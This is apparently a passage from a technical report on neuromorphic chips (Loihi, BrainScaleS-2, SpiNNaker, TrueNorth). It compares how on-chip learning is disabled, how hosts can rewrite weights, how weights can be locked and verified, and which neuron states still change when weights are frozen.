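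To make a Dense connection learn, the user replaces it with a LearningDense connection, supplies a rule, and links the receiving neuron's output back to the connection so that the rule can access that neuron's spikes. The user then runs the new network. The static Dense connection has no link back from the receiving neuron, no tag and no traces.

In the 2019 source code of Nengo, another software package that can run networks on Loihi, each group of synapses has a learning setting that is off by default. The function that turns it on also sets the size and decay of the traces, changes the learning fields in the synapses' stored format and sets the learning epoch to four time steps. It also multiplies the learning rate by the epoch length, presumably because one update now replaces four.

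Loihi has no built-in learning rules, only those that users define, according to a reply to Nguyen in *Loihi learning rules*, a thread on Nengo's user forum.

A learning-enabled connection can also keep its weights fixed. In Lava's rule format, the formulas for weight, delay and tag are all empty by default. If the user fills in only the tag formula, the synapse is still plastic because its tag changes, but its weight stays the same.

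A complete formula can also leave a weight unchanged. If the coefficients in the running STDP example were 0 instead of 1/8, the engine would calculate a change of 0 at the end of each epoch and the weight would stay at 50. The weight would also stay the same under Lava's default, in which a spike adds 0 to a trace, because an STDP rule without further settings would multiply its coefficients by traces that never rise.

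If a learning rule has a third factor, setting that signal to 0 turns learning off without changing the rule's formula. In Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues' network, the signal was 0 between training examples.

These arrangements have the same effect on the weights but give the engine different amounts of work. The second column below follows from the measurement on Loihi 2 in which the engine read every learning-enabled synapse, including those whose rule changed nothing.

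| Arrangement | Does the engine still read the synapse? | What would let the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Static connection | No | A learning-enabled connection with a rule, in a rebuilt network |
| Learning-enabled connection with no formula for the weight | Yes | A new formula |
| Formula with coefficients of 0 | Yes | New coefficients |
| Formula multiplied by a third factor of 0 | Yes | A nonzero signal while the network runs |

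The last arrangement is the easiest to reverse because a signal holds learning back, and a reward spike can change that signal during a run without a new program or a restart.

By comparison, the learning epoch is a poor way to turn learning off. Lengthening it from 4 steps to 63, the maximum on the first Loihi, makes updates less frequent but doesn't stop them. The published range starts at 0, which could mean that the learning engine never runs or could be a code for the shortest epoch.

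A learning rule with a regularly evaluated decay term could shrink a weight even while no neuron is active, so a silent network does not guarantee fixed weights.

### Who can change Loihi's settings

The host builds the configuration that determines which synapses can learn. Nengo's hardware code assigns the network to cores, checks it and builds the configuration before connecting to the chip and running the network. Nengo's own learning rule also needs a small C program on one of the embedded x86 processors, and the host must create this program before connecting. With Nengo, turning on learning in a static network therefore requires rebuilding and restarting it.

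The chip itself may not need a restart to turn learning on. According to Davies's 2019 slides, each core receives its management commands "in-band", over the same on-chip network that carries spikes. The core puts these commands in order at a single point. This suggests that a setting could change between spikes while the rest of the chip kept running, although the slides don't describe turning on learning this way.

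In-band management also means that Loihi has no separate configuration wires for an engineer to disconnect after loading the weights. The on-chip network has two physical networks, but the chip spreads its spikes over both. As long as spikes can reach a core, there is also a physical path for commands that rewrite its learning settings.

Although spikes and commands share a path, not every spike can act as a command. The x86 processors' listed tasks include network configuration, and the host can reach the chip from outside, but Davies's slides don't specify which senders a core accepts commands from. The learning engine can write only weights, delays and tags, so according to the published description, a learning rule could not rewrite its own microcode or make a static synapse plastic.

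Loihi doesn't retain the setting that turns learning off when it loses power. Its cores use SRAM, so the microcode, synapse formats and weights should all be lost too. The chip can't run its old network until the host configures it again, and the new configuration determines whether learning is on. Keeping learning off after a power loss therefore depends on the host's files and software.

### Is there one switch for the whole chip?

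For Loihi, Davies's slides name a profile number that selects each synapse's learning rule, Nengo's code has a learning setting for each group of synapses, and Lava sets learning separately for each connection. None of these sources documents a bit that disables learning across the whole chip.

That isn't strong evidence that Loihi lacks one. Intel restricted much of its low-level documentation, including details of NxSDK, the development kit that outside software used to configure the chip. According to Nengo's *Release history*, its developers obscured non-public information about NxSDK in June 2019 and restored the readable names of its functions in January 2022. The versions in between had encoded text in place of many names and values. Readers of that code could see that Nengo enabled learning for a group of synapses, but not every value it wrote to the chip.

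When Renner and colleagues switched off learning in their trained network, energy use fell so sharply that the learning engine almost certainly stopped running rather than continuing to calculate zeros. They may have used one global setting or many local ones.

Some learning functions that Loihi 2 supports have stayed off for anyone limited to Lava because the software was missing. Intel launched the chip in 2021, and Lava's *Releases* lists two-factor learning rules, which use the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, as newly enabled on it in December 2022. A tutorial by Intel (2022) covers STDP with reward, which needs a third factor calculated by the receiving neuron. Loihi 2 can make that calculation, but the tutorial's neuron model ran only on a conventional processor, and Intel promised on-chip support for later.

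### Frozen weights under a running engine

CLP-SNN, the object-recognition network on Loihi 2, freezes each prototype's weights after a single update, according to *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*. The learning engine keeps running because other neurons still have to learn.

An unused prototype neuron starts with weights of 0 and a learning rate of 1. If no stored example matches an image, or if the winning neuron gives the wrong answer, another neuron called the modulator sends out the identity number of the next unused prototype. The neuron with that number sets its third factor to 1. At the end of the epoch, the engine applies

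Δw = α·(r·x − |r|·y·w)

with α = 1, r = 1 and y = 0. The second term disappears, and the change in each weight equals the input. For the inputs 0.8 and 0.6, which the chip represents as 102 and 77, the two weights go from 0 to 102 and 77.

The modulator then moves on to the next number. When the next image arrives, the first neuron should have a third factor of 0, so the formula gives a change of 0 for both weights. They stay at 102 and 77 even if the neuron later gives a wrong answer, because the network no longer sends it a learning signal. The rule is still in place, and the synapses have not been declared static.

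The engine still reads the synapses of every frozen prototype after each image, so an update takes as long as it would if the prototypes kept adapting, as Hajizada and colleagues note. Timing the updates would therefore not show whether a particular prototype was frozen.

Withholding the correct answers wouldn't turn off learning in this network either. A wrong answer leads to a new prototype only if a program on the host reports it, but the neuron that detects unfamiliar inputs is on the chip and activates the modulator directly. According to the published design, an image unlike any stored example would still cause the engine to write a new set of weights if an unused neuron remained.

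In the full version of CLP-SNN, feedback from the host keeps adjusting the prototypes. In the on-chip version, the host's only feedback is a request for a new prototype after a wrong answer. Hajizada and colleagues attribute this restriction to current software, so restoring the full rule should require new software, not a new chip.

The formula also shows how much this kind of freezing depends on the signal. If a neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a learning rate still at 1 received the inputs 0.8 and 0.6 and a third factor of 1 again, the rule would change its weights to about 0.82 and 0.63. The new example would almost replace the old one. The same signal would not change the weight of a static connection.

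### BrainScaleS-2

BrainScaleS-2's weights stay the same if neither of its two PPUs runs a program that changes them. All of the learning hardware, which consists of the sensors in the synapses, the converters and the PPUs, stays on the chip when learning is off.

On BrainScaleS-2, the host compiles the learning program and has it written into the PPU's on-chip memory, and a reset signal then controls whether the PPU runs (Müller, Mauch and colleagues, 2020, *Extending BrainScaleS OS for BrainScaleS-2*). A user can therefore turn learning off by loading no learning program or by holding the PPU in reset.

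Reset is the stricter of the two because a processor in reset carries out no instructions. It can't change a weight, but it also can't calibrate neurons or record their voltages for chip-in-the-loop training. Both processors have to be in reset to prevent them from changing weights anywhere on the chip. Each PPU normally updates its own half, but its general-purpose part can reach the other components over the configuration bus, so stopping one processor doesn't by itself protect the weights in its half.

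Running a program with no learning rule keeps the PPU available for other jobs, but that program can still change the weights, because the PPU can write to every synapse. A program may also contain more than one rule. Müller and colleagues ran two on a single PPU of a prototype, one to keep the neurons' firing rates steady and one to learn input patterns, with a simple scheduler to time them. Removing the pattern-learning rule would have left the firing-rate rule still changing weights.

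Their software can also find a named variable in a compiled program and change its value without recompiling. If a programmer made the learning rate such a variable, the host could set it to 0, and the PPU would run its updates without changing anything, much like Loihi's engine with coefficients of 0. Setting the variable back to its earlier value would restore learning.

Disabling the sensors would be a less reliable way to turn learning off, because their place in the design suggests that this would stop only some rules. STDP would lose its measurements of spike timing, but a rule based on firing rates could continue. Müller and colleagues document the reset and the program memory, but not a master switch for the sensors. Frozen weights stay fixed even with the sensors on, because a measurement can't affect a weight until the PPU reads it and writes a new value.

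Two parts of the system can write to the chip's settings during an experiment: the FPGA, which carries out the host's commands, and the PPUs. An experiment starts with a list of timed commands from the host. These write about 350 KiB of settings to configure all the chip's components, wait for the analog circuits to settle, and then start the network and the PPU program.

To turn learning on, a user adds a learning program to the next run. Spilger and colleagues' software compiles the program in seconds, and the chip doesn't need a power cycle. The FPGA can issue writes at chosen times, so it could probably also start the PPU partway through a run.

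In practice, this means learning stays off only briefly. Runs typically last milliseconds, and Müller and colleagues' system lets several researchers share one chip remotely and fits short experiments between the steps of a long one. Because learning is turned off for a run rather than for the whole chip, one researcher's network could run with frozen weights and the next researcher's could learn on the same synapses a moment later.

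A power failure should erase the PPU's program, since its memory is SRAM. The host then has to reload the network's configuration as well as any learning program, so, as on Loihi, what the host loads determines whether the chip learns.

### SpiNNaker

When learning is off, SpiNNaker's ARM cores still simulate neurons and apply weights, so no circuit is left unused, but the cores do less computation.

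In the sPyNNaker software, whether weights can change depends on the program in a core's instruction memory and the format of the synapse table in external memory. If the program has no plasticity functions, it can't calculate a weight change. Even if it has them, the weights of static projections stay fixed, because the core never writes their rows of the table back.

To turn on learning, a user marks a projection as plastic in the Python script and chooses a rule. The host software then has to produce rows in the plastic format and load a program that contains the rule. This is routine for someone with the script, but the network has to start a new run.

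The restart can be slow for a large network. To test their BCPNN network with learning off, Knight and colleagues had to move its weights to the host and back. The processor did not require this restart. A learning rule is ordinary C code, so a programmer could have it check a stored configuration setting before every update, and one write to memory would then switch learning on or off.

A SpiNNaker core's weights can change even if it runs no plasticity code, because all 18 cores on a chip share the external memory. In Galluppi and colleagues' arrangement, the neuron core treated every synapse as static while a neighbouring core rewrote the weights. Confirming that a network's weights are frozen therefore requires knowing what every core with access to its synapse table is running.

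Galluppi and colleagues' arrangement may also allow an easier way to pause learning. If the plasticity core stopped, the neuron core could continue with the most recent weights, and learning could resume when the plasticity core restarted. Neither core would need a new program. This is an inference from how the cores divide the work, which Galluppi and colleagues designed for speed and flexibility rather than to pause learning.

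SpiNNaker's instruction memory and external memory lose their contents without power, so the host has to load the programs and weights again. The same reasoning applies to SpiNNaker2, which also runs its learning rules as programs. Its circuits for exponentials and random numbers speed up learning, but they change weights only when a program uses them to do so.

### Changes still waiting when learning stops

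When learning is turned off, the stored weight may differ from the value the rule should have reached by then. In the running example, the first two spikes should have raised the weight from 50 to 56.23 by 30 ms. If learning stops at that point, the three chips that can learn hold different values.

| Chip | Stored weight at 30 ms | Information not yet used |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi, with a four-step epoch | 56 or 57 | Any spikes since the last epoch ended |
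| BrainScaleS-2 (30 µs on the chip), before the PPU reads the synapse | 50 | A sensor total of 0.195 V |
| SpiNNaker, with deferred STDP | 50 | The output spike in the core's local memory |

Copying the weights from SpiNNaker into a static network at 30 ms would lose the increase. On BrainScaleS-2, the increase could still happen later. A total of 0.195 V would take more than a second to drain away at the leakage Friedmann and colleagues measured near room temperature, and a typical run is far shorter than that. The sensors would also keep recording new spike pairs if the network kept running, so a learning program that resumed without first resetting the totals would change weights partly based on spikes that occurred while learning was off.

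### Silicon, firmware or setting

Loihi is the hardest of the four to classify because its microcode resembles a program. The microcode counts as a configuration setting, however, because it only selects what the fixed learning engine does. The choice between static and learning-enabled synapses is also a configuration setting. Learning methods that calculate errors on an x86 processor also use firmware. BrainScaleS-2 relies more on firmware, since its learning rule is a program, but the reset setting determines whether the processor runs it.

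The effort in the table assumes that the user has the usual software and access to the host.

| Chip | Class | What keeps learning off | Who can change it | Effort to turn learning on | After a loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | Fixed silicon | The absence of a learning circuit | Only the designer of a new chip | Impossible on an existing chip | Still can't learn; the host reloads the weights |
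| Loihi and Loihi 2 | Configuration setting | Static synapses, or a rule that produces no change | The host; also x86 programs or reward spikes if the rule only lacks a signal | Moderate for static synapses, which need a rule and a rebuilt network; very low if only a signal is missing | Depends on the configuration that the host loads next |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Firmware, with a reset setting | No learning program, or both PPUs in reset | The host through the FPGA; a running PPU program can also start changing weights | Low: load a learning program for the next run | No learning until the host loads a learning program |
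| SpiNNaker | Firmware | Programs without plasticity code, or static rows in the synapse table | The host; programs on neighbouring cores can also change the weights | Moderate: load a different program, rebuild the synapse table and start a new run | No learning until the host loads a learning program |

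## Weight changes made from outside the chip, and how they can be locked and checked

Turning off on-chip learning stops a chip from changing its own weights, but a host can still change them. This matters to anyone who needs fixed weights, such as an engineer who tests a network once and wants to rely on the result for years. That engineer could insist on a chip without learning circuits, or accept one that can learn if its settings are locked and checked.

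The argument for leaving out learning circuits is that a setting that disables them is easy to change. A software fault, a careless update or an attacker could turn learning on, so someone would have to check the setting on every device after every restart. If the circuits are absent, a single check of the chip's design covers every copy.

The case for a locked setting is that unwanted weight changes do the same harm whatever causes them. Every chip has to be loaded with weights, so even a chip without learning circuits needs protection against unwanted reloading. If that protection also stops learning circuits from writing to the weight memory, including them does no harm. The manufacturer can then sell the same design to users who want learning and users who don't.

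### Training with the chip in the loop

An outside computer can train a chip if it can send inputs, observe outputs and rewrite weights. None of this requires a learning circuit. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, trained BrainScaleS-2 this way to recognise MNIST digits, using a network of 256 inputs, 246 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Training repeats five steps:

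1. The host shrinks an image to 16 by 16 pixels and turns it into spikes. A pixel of brightness x spikes after 8·ln(x/(x − 0.2)) µs, so a pixel at full brightness (1) spikes after 1.8 µs and one at 0.4 after 5.5 µs. A pixel at 0.2 or below never spikes.
2. The chip runs the network. The output neurons don't fire, and the one whose voltage rises highest gives the answer.
3. A program on the PPU triggers the converters, which measure the neurons' voltages every 1.7 µs. The host collects these measurements and the recorded spike times.
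4. The host compares the answer with the correct digit and works backwards through a software model of the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error.
5. The host adjusts the weights, rounds them to whole numbers between −63 and 63, and writes them to the chip. Each weight occupies a pair of synapses, one excitatory and one inhibitory.

In the fourth step, backpropagation usually has no slope to use, because a neuron either fires or doesn't, and a tiny change in a weight rarely changes its output. Cramer and colleagues therefore substitute an artificial slope, called a surrogate gradient, which is steepest when the voltage is close to the threshold. They also replace the model's voltages with the measured ones. If the model predicts that a neuron reached 80% of its threshold but the real neuron reached 95%, the host treats the neuron as having nearly fired.

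Rounding in the fifth step doesn't erase small changes, because the software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, as Esser and colleagues' training software did for TrueNorth.

After 100 passes through the training images, the network recognised 97.2% of new digits. Rotating the training images slightly and randomly switching off neurons during training raised this to 97.6%. The same network trained and run entirely in software scored 97.5% without these changes and 98.0% with them. Once trained, the chip classified 85,000 images per second at about 200 mW, but these figures exclude the computer that did the training.

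The network learned to read digits through weight changes made from outside the chip between runs, while the weights stayed fixed during each run. An inspector who checked only the chip's learning settings would have missed these changes.

The training also adapted to the individual chip. Cramer and colleagues deliberately mistuned the neurons' thresholds and time constants while the software still assumed that all neurons were identical. Accuracy barely fell until the settings varied by more than 30%, which is more variation than on an uncalibrated chip. Weights calculated outside the chip can therefore compensate for uneven circuits, as on-chip learning had done in the Pong experiment on BrainScaleS-2.

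This experiment used converters that Heidelberg built for hybrid plasticity, but an earlier one did not use voltage measurements. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes a conventional network that lost much of its accuracy when the researchers transferred it to BrainScaleS-1. They continued training with the chip in the loop, measuring only how often each neuron fired over batches of 1,200 images. According to *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020), this kind of training can restore the lost performance.

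How fast an outside computer can train a chip depends partly on the chip. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) runs each part of a divided network on BrainScaleS-2 for 30 µs per digit. One part therefore takes 1.8 seconds to run all 60,000 MNIST training images, not counting data transfer and the host's calculations. DYNAP-SE, another chip with analog circuits, runs in real time. If it ran for 100 ms per image, the same set would take 100 minutes.

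*Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports training DYNAP-SE "on-chip", although the host calculates every weight update. The phrase alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a chip can learn by itself.

### Reloading TrueNorth

TrueNorth meets the same three conditions for outside training, and a host can rewrite its crossbar bits any number of times. In the IBM patent *Peripheral device interconnections for neurosynaptic systems*, Akopyan, Alvarez-Icaza Rivera and colleagues (2019) call the file that programs a core "static", but the term describes only the file, and the memory can accept a different one later.

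IBM's boards load these files through a companion device. *A Scale-up Synaptic Supercomputer (NS16e)* (Modha, 2016) describes a system with 16 TrueNorth chips and a Zynq, a component that combines an FPGA with two ARM processor cores. An ordinary server sends the network to the board, and the FPGA translates between the server's data and the chips' spikes. The network's settings enter the chips through scan chains, lines of storage cells that pass bits along one after another. Loading takes about 30 seconds, depending on the size of the network. IBM left the Zynq's ARM cores disabled on this version of the board to save power.

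A single command can prepare the data, train a network on the server's graphics processors, load it and run it. A short script that repeated this command with new data would turn the server and the board into a slow learning system. At 30 seconds per load, loading alone would take more than eight hours for 1,000 weight updates. TrueNorth's lack of learning circuits therefore limits how quickly its weights can change, which helps protect against sudden changes but not gradual ones.

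The closest published example of repeated retraining for TrueNorth is a system for predicting epileptic seizures, which Kiral-Kornek, Roy and colleagues (2017) described in *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using Big Data and Deep Learning*. They used brain recordings from ten patients. Because the signals changed over time, they trained a new network after each month of data, leaving out the oldest recordings, and used it for the following month. On average, the system predicted 69% of seizures and showed a warning 27% of the time.

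However, Kiral-Kornek and colleagues developed and tested these networks on a conventional high-performance computer, and moved the full system to TrueNorth for only one patient. The study supports monthly retraining of a network intended for the chip, but it doesn't show that anyone reloaded a chip every month. The researchers also wanted a wearable device that an expert wouldn't have to reconfigure regularly. Such a device would have to load its monthly updates automatically, and a fault or an attacker could change the weights by the same route.

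Disconnecting a device from its host doesn't necessarily prevent outside weight changes either, because a computer that can write the weights may be on the same board as the chip. Pehle and colleagues describe a mobile version of BrainScaleS-2 with a Zynq whose ARM cores can run Linux, so the system works without an external host. A chip without learning circuits can't calculate new weights, but keeping its weights fixed also requires control of every computer that can write to it.

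### Locks, fuses and signatures

Engineers have four common ways to control what a computer can write to a chip:

- A write lock makes the chip ignore attempts to change part of its memory. Software typically loads the data and then sets a lock bit, which only a reset can clear.
- A one-time fuse is a storage cell that can change once and never change back. It keeps its value without power.
- A signed program carries a code that its developer produced with a secret key. The device checks the code with a matching public key and rejects the program if anyone has altered it. A file of weights can carry a signature too.
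- Secure start-up begins with permanent code in the device, which checks the first program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on.

These methods work best together. A reset clears a write lock, so with the lock alone, an intruder could reset the chip and load different weights. With secure start-up, a reset also restarts the chip from its permanent code, which accepts only signed files. That code can load the approved weights and set the lock before any other software runs. Fuses can record which key to trust or permanently disable a debugging port. Fuses would be impractical for the weights themselves, since TrueNorth has 268 million crossbar bits.

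A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the network works well or whether the program contains a learning rule. Anyone who holds the secret key can also sign new weights. This is useful for correcting mistakes, but it means the weights are fixed only for people without the key.

A lock on the weights would have to work differently on each chip. On Loihi, it would have to block the learning engine as well as the host, because both write to the same synaptic memory. On BrainScaleS-2, it would have to stop the FPGA and both PPUs from writing weights. On SpiNNaker, it would have to stop all 18 cores from writing to the synapse table in their shared memory. On TrueNorth, locking the whole memory would stop the network, because each neuron's changing potential is in the same 410-bit word as its synapses. Locking the scan chains would be more practical.

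### What the makers describe

For BrainScaleS-2, Müller and colleagues mention no signature check or write lock. They call configuration "secure" because the software catches mistakes such as a value outside the permitted range. A debugger can pause a PPU program on the chip, inspect it and replace its instructions. Some settings can be reached through two connections, one of them the standard JTAG testing port, so a lock would have to cover both.

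IBM's description of loading the 16-chip TrueNorth board doesn't include a signature check either. The board has "electronic fuses", but these shut the system down if the power supply fails and don't protect data. Someone could also use the board's JTAG connector to reprogram the Zynq, the device that loads the weights.

These omissions are only weak evidence that the protections don't exist, because papers about research chips explain how to use the chips, and researchers usually want to change settings freely. The accounts of how Loihi and SpiNNaker learn don't show whether either has locks, fuses or signature checks. A locked setting could in principle keep weights fixed, but a buyer would need the manufacturer to confirm that the chip and board have the necessary hardware and that it is turned on.

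### Reading the weights back

Even without a lock, an engineer can read the weights from the chip and compare them with a reference file. On BrainScaleS-2, Müller and colleagues' software lets the host schedule both reads and writes of settings in one list of timed commands. A single experiment could therefore read the weights, run the network and read the weights again.

The other chips that can learn also allow weights to be read back in some form. Knight and colleagues moved learned weights from SpiNNaker to a host, and Michaelis and colleagues compared weights from a real Loihi chip with those in their emulator. TrueNorth's scan chains might also allow weights to be read, since engineers commonly use such chains to shift bits out as well as in, but IBM's post mentions only configuration.

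BrainScaleS-2's synapses hold 256 KiB of data, including addresses and sensor adjustments, and reading it back would take about 2 ms at the full speed of the system's network connection. Since a typical run lasts only milliseconds, checking after every run could take as long as the run itself. If the reference file is trustworthy, the host could instead reload the weights before each run, which would undo any earlier change but not reveal it.

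A checksum makes the comparison easier by reducing many values to one number. The checksum in this example multiplies each weight by its position in the list and adds the results. The first weight comes from the running STDP example and rises from 50 to 54.

| Situation | Weights | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 50, 30, 12, 41 | 50 + 60 + 36 + 164 = 310 |
| After the run, if STDP changed the first weight | 54, 30, 12, 41 | 54 + 60 + 36 + 164 = 314 |
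| After the run, if the second weight also fell by 2 | 54, 28, 12, 41 | 54 + 56 + 36 + 164 = 310 |
| After the run, if the first weight rose to 54 and returned to 50 | 50, 30, 12, 41 | 50 + 60 + 36 + 164 = 310 |

The checksum catches the single change but misses the two changes that cancel out. A cryptographic hash, a much more complicated checksum, would catch both because nobody can feasibly find two different lists that give the same result.

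Comparing the two checksums cannot catch the temporary change in the last row, because the weights are the same at both readings. More frequent readings would be more likely to catch it, and a circuit that counted every write to the weight memory would detect it. A matching checksum shows only that the weights are the same as before the run. To confirm that they are the approved weights, the engineer has to compare the checksum with that of the reference file.

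The engineer must also choose which bits the checksum covers. A checksum of all of TrueNorth's core memory would change whenever a neuron's potential changed, even if every synapse stayed the same. A checksum of the weights alone would not detect a changed threshold. If the computer that can rewrite the weights also calculates the checksum, a malicious program on it could change the first weight to 54 and still report 310. A separate device should therefore read the memory and calculate the checksum.

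### When equal weights behave differently

Two digital chips with the same settings, starting state, inputs and pseudorandom numbers should produce the same spikes, so matching memory is strong evidence of matching behaviour. IBM relied on this when it compared the 16-chip TrueNorth board's results with simulations to find faulty components. An engineer can therefore check both the stored bits and the resulting spikes against an exact reference.

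On BrainScaleS-2, users can check only the stored bits exactly. Because the analog circuits vary and drift, two chips with the same weights can behave differently, and so can one chip at different times.

The engineer would also have to test the network's behaviour, for example with a fixed set of images, and decide how much variation to accept. At the speed Cramer and colleagues reported, BrainScaleS-2 could classify 10,000 test images in about 0.12 seconds. But such a test can miss faults that the network tolerates. When they silenced 15% of the hidden neurons in a network trained to tolerate such losses, its error rose by only 10%, which is roughly 25 more mistakes in 10,000 images if its original error rate was about 2.5%. A change to a single weight would probably not noticeably affect the score, but comparing the stored bits would reveal it.

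## What can still change when synaptic weights are frozen

A chip with frozen weights can still respond differently to the same input, because its response also depends on the neurons' potentials and thresholds, the delays between neurons, and which neurons connect to which. On each of the four chips, the network's own activity changes at least one of these. An engineer who has locked and checked the weights therefore still has to check the other stored values.

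### Delays and tags

Loihi's learning engine can change a synapse's delay and tag as well as its weight. BrainScaleS-2's synapses don't store a delay or a tag. SpiNNaker's standard software treats delays as fixed, but a learning rule can add tag-like values. TrueNorth has no circuit that changes a delay.

Changing a delay can matter as much as changing a weight. In the first example of a spiking neuron, with weights of 50 and 30 and a leak of −5, the total reached 115 when both inputs arrived together in the third step. If a rule had lengthened the second input's delay by one step, the total would have been 85 in the third step and 110 in the fourth. With a threshold of 112, the neuron would fire only if the inputs arrived together.

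Making a Loihi synapse static stops changes to its weight, delay and tag, whereas removing only the weight's formula still allows the delay and tag to change. In one rule that Davies gives, the tag drifts towards a low or a high value, and the weight moves towards the tag when the receiving neuron fires. With only the weight's formula removed, the tag could keep drifting, and the weight would start to follow it once the formula was restored.

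### Synapses that weaken with use

Short-term plasticity is a temporary change in a synapse's effect, caused by its recent use. Suppose each spike reduces the effect of the next one by a fifth, and the synapse recovers during a pause. Three quick spikes through a synapse with a weight of 50 then have effects of 50, 40 and 32. The stored weight stays at 50 throughout, so reading it back would not show the change.

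BrainScaleS-2 supports short-term plasticity by modulating spikes on the sending side of the synapse, according to Pehle and colleagues. The modulation doesn't rewrite the weight, so holding the two PPUs in reset probably wouldn't stop it. For SpiNNaker, the sPyNNaker user guide lists STDP and rewiring but not short-term plasticity, though a programmer could add it. Davies's overview of Loihi doesn't list short-term plasticity either. On Loihi 2, a neuron's program could probably imitate it by sending smaller graded spikes after the neuron has fired often. A TrueNorth synapse is a single bit, so it can't store a record of recent use.

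Short-term plasticity can have a large effect on a network. Spiking networks that generate examples of what they have learned tend to get stuck on variations of one pattern. Leng, Martel and colleagues (2018) report in *Spiking neurons with short-term synaptic plasticity form superior generative networks* that short-term plasticity helps such networks move between patterns about as well as conventional methods that need much more computation.

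### Thresholds that follow activity

A Loihi neuron can adjust its own threshold to keep its activity within a chosen range. Davies gives the change as

ΔV = β · (a − a_min) if a < a_min

ΔV = β · (a − a_max) if a > a_max

where a is a trace of the neuron's recent activity, a_min and a_max are the limits of the range, and β scales the change. Between the limits, the threshold stays where it is. The chip applies the formula at regular intervals, which users usually set to the length of the learning epoch.

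Suppose the neuron from the earlier example has a threshold of 120, with limits of 20 and 60 and β = 1. The last column shows how it would respond to the input pattern that raises its total to 115.

| Interval | Activity trace | Change in threshold | New threshold | Response to the same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 120 | Silent |
| 1 | 14 | 14 − 20 = −6 | 114 | Fires |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 114 | Fires |
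| 3 | 75 | 75 − 60 = +15 | 129 | Silent |

The weights are 50 and 30 in every row. In the STDP example, raising the first weight to about 54 also made this neuron fire, so a lower threshold can have the same effect as learning.

Making the synapses static shouldn't stop the threshold from changing, because the formula uses no synapse variables and Davies describes the adjustment as a feature of the neuron. He doesn't say whether disabling the learning engine would stop it. The formula has no term that returns the threshold to its starting value, so a threshold of 114 would stay there while the trace remained between 20 and 60.

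BrainScaleS-2's adaptation current also makes an active neuron harder to excite, but it decays to zero afterwards. The neuron circuit produces this current without the PPUs, so it keeps working when weight learning stops, unless the user disconnects it. A PPU program could also lower a threshold without changing any weight. On SpiNNaker, sPyNNaker offers a neuron model with adaptation, which also works with static synapses.

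TrueNorth stores a threshold for each neuron, but the tick described earlier updates only the neuron's potential. An engineer could probably imitate adaptation with a second neuron that fires after the first and inhibits it.

### Potentials and circulating spikes

Neurons' membrane potentials still change when the weights are frozen, and a neuron that starts at 40 needs less input to fire than one that starts at 0.

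Potentials usually leak away, but a network can hold information for much longer in a loop. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 40, a leak of −5 and a connection to itself with a weight of 50. Once a single input spike makes it fire, its own spike and the leak bring its potential from 0 to 45 in the next step, so it fires again. It keeps firing until another neuron inhibits it, without any change in a weight. TrueNorth could run this loop, because a neuron can send its spikes to an input line of its own core.

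Whether frozen weights "fix" a chip's behaviour depends on what "fix" means. Even on a digital chip that matches its simulator exactly, the output depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. This matters little for a network without loops that classifies separate images, but a great deal for one whose neurons feed back into each other.

### Moving a synapse to a new partner

Structural plasticity changes which neurons connect to which. On BrainScaleS-2, a PPU program can do this by changing the sender's address stored in a synapse. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (Billaudelle, Cramer and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that gives a synapse a randomly chosen new sender and a low starting weight whenever its weight falls below a limit. If the limit were 15 and the starting weight 20, a synapse with a weight of 12 might switch its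 sender from neuron 9 to neuron 14 and start again at 20.

The main reason for rewiring was that synapses were scarce. The prototype had only 32 per neuron, and the program kept that number constant while it searched for more useful inputs. In a test on the petal measurements of three iris species, each output neuron's synapses came to cluster on neighbouring inputs, so the wiring reflected the training data. Rewiring a synapse takes only one write to its address memory, plus a few simple instructions.

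This program depends on weight learning to determine which synapses become weak. Without the weight updates, every synapse below 15 would move once, restart at 20 and never move again. But another program could change addresses without changing any weights. In the earlier example, the weights 50, 30, 12 and 41 gave a checksum of 310, which would stay the same if the third synapse moved to a different neuron, so the check has to cover the addresses too. Holding both PPUs in reset prevents either kind of program from running.

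On SpiNNaker, rewiring means adding or removing entries in the synapse table. Bogdan, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Structural Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Many-Core Neuromorphic System*, used two layers of 256 neurons, each arranged in a 16 by 16 grid. Every neuron in the second layer had 32 places for incoming synapses. Ten times per millisecond, the software picked one of these places at random. If it was empty, the software chose a neuron that had just spiked and connected it with probability

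p · exp(−δ²/(2σ²))

where δ is the distance between the two neurons on the grid. For connections between the layers, p was 0.16 and σ was 2.5, so the probability was about 10% at a distance of 2.5 and 2% at a distance of 5. If the place was occupied, the software removed the synapse with a probability of 2.45% if its weight was below half the maximum, and 0.0136% otherwise.

The layer had 8,192 places, and the software reached each one about 1.2 times a second, so a weak synapse would last about 33 seconds on average and a strong one about 100 minutes. STDP strengthened the useful synapses, and rewiring then preserved the result in the pattern of connections. Bogdan and colleagues found that the two processes together produced a more orderly map between the layers than STDP alone.

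SpiNNaker users can also turn on rewiring without STDP. The sPyNNaker guide lists a structural mechanism for static weights, so a network with "static" weights can still change its connections. Bogdan and Furber (2018), in *Simulating synaptic rewiring on SpiNNaker*, used rewiring without any weight-changing rule to train a network to classify MNIST digits. It reached 78% accuracy, which is poor for MNIST, and represented each digit only by an average image. The result also depended on connecting to neurons that had recently spiked. With randomly chosen partners, the network would have needed STDP or some other way to protect useful synapses.

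A missing connection can reasonably be defined as a weight of 0, in which case rewiring changes weights. But a lock or checksum limited to the stored weight values does not cover missing connections.

Loihi's learning engine can't rewire a network by itself, and TrueNorth has no circuit that changes its connections. Rewiring is also inconvenient for most simulators. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) notes that they normally keep the connection structure in memory unchanged while a network runs.

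### Learning a task without changing a weight

Changes in neuron state can do more than shift a response. They can let a network learn a new task. A very simple case is a running estimate:

new estimate = 0.5 · old estimate + 0.5 · correct answer

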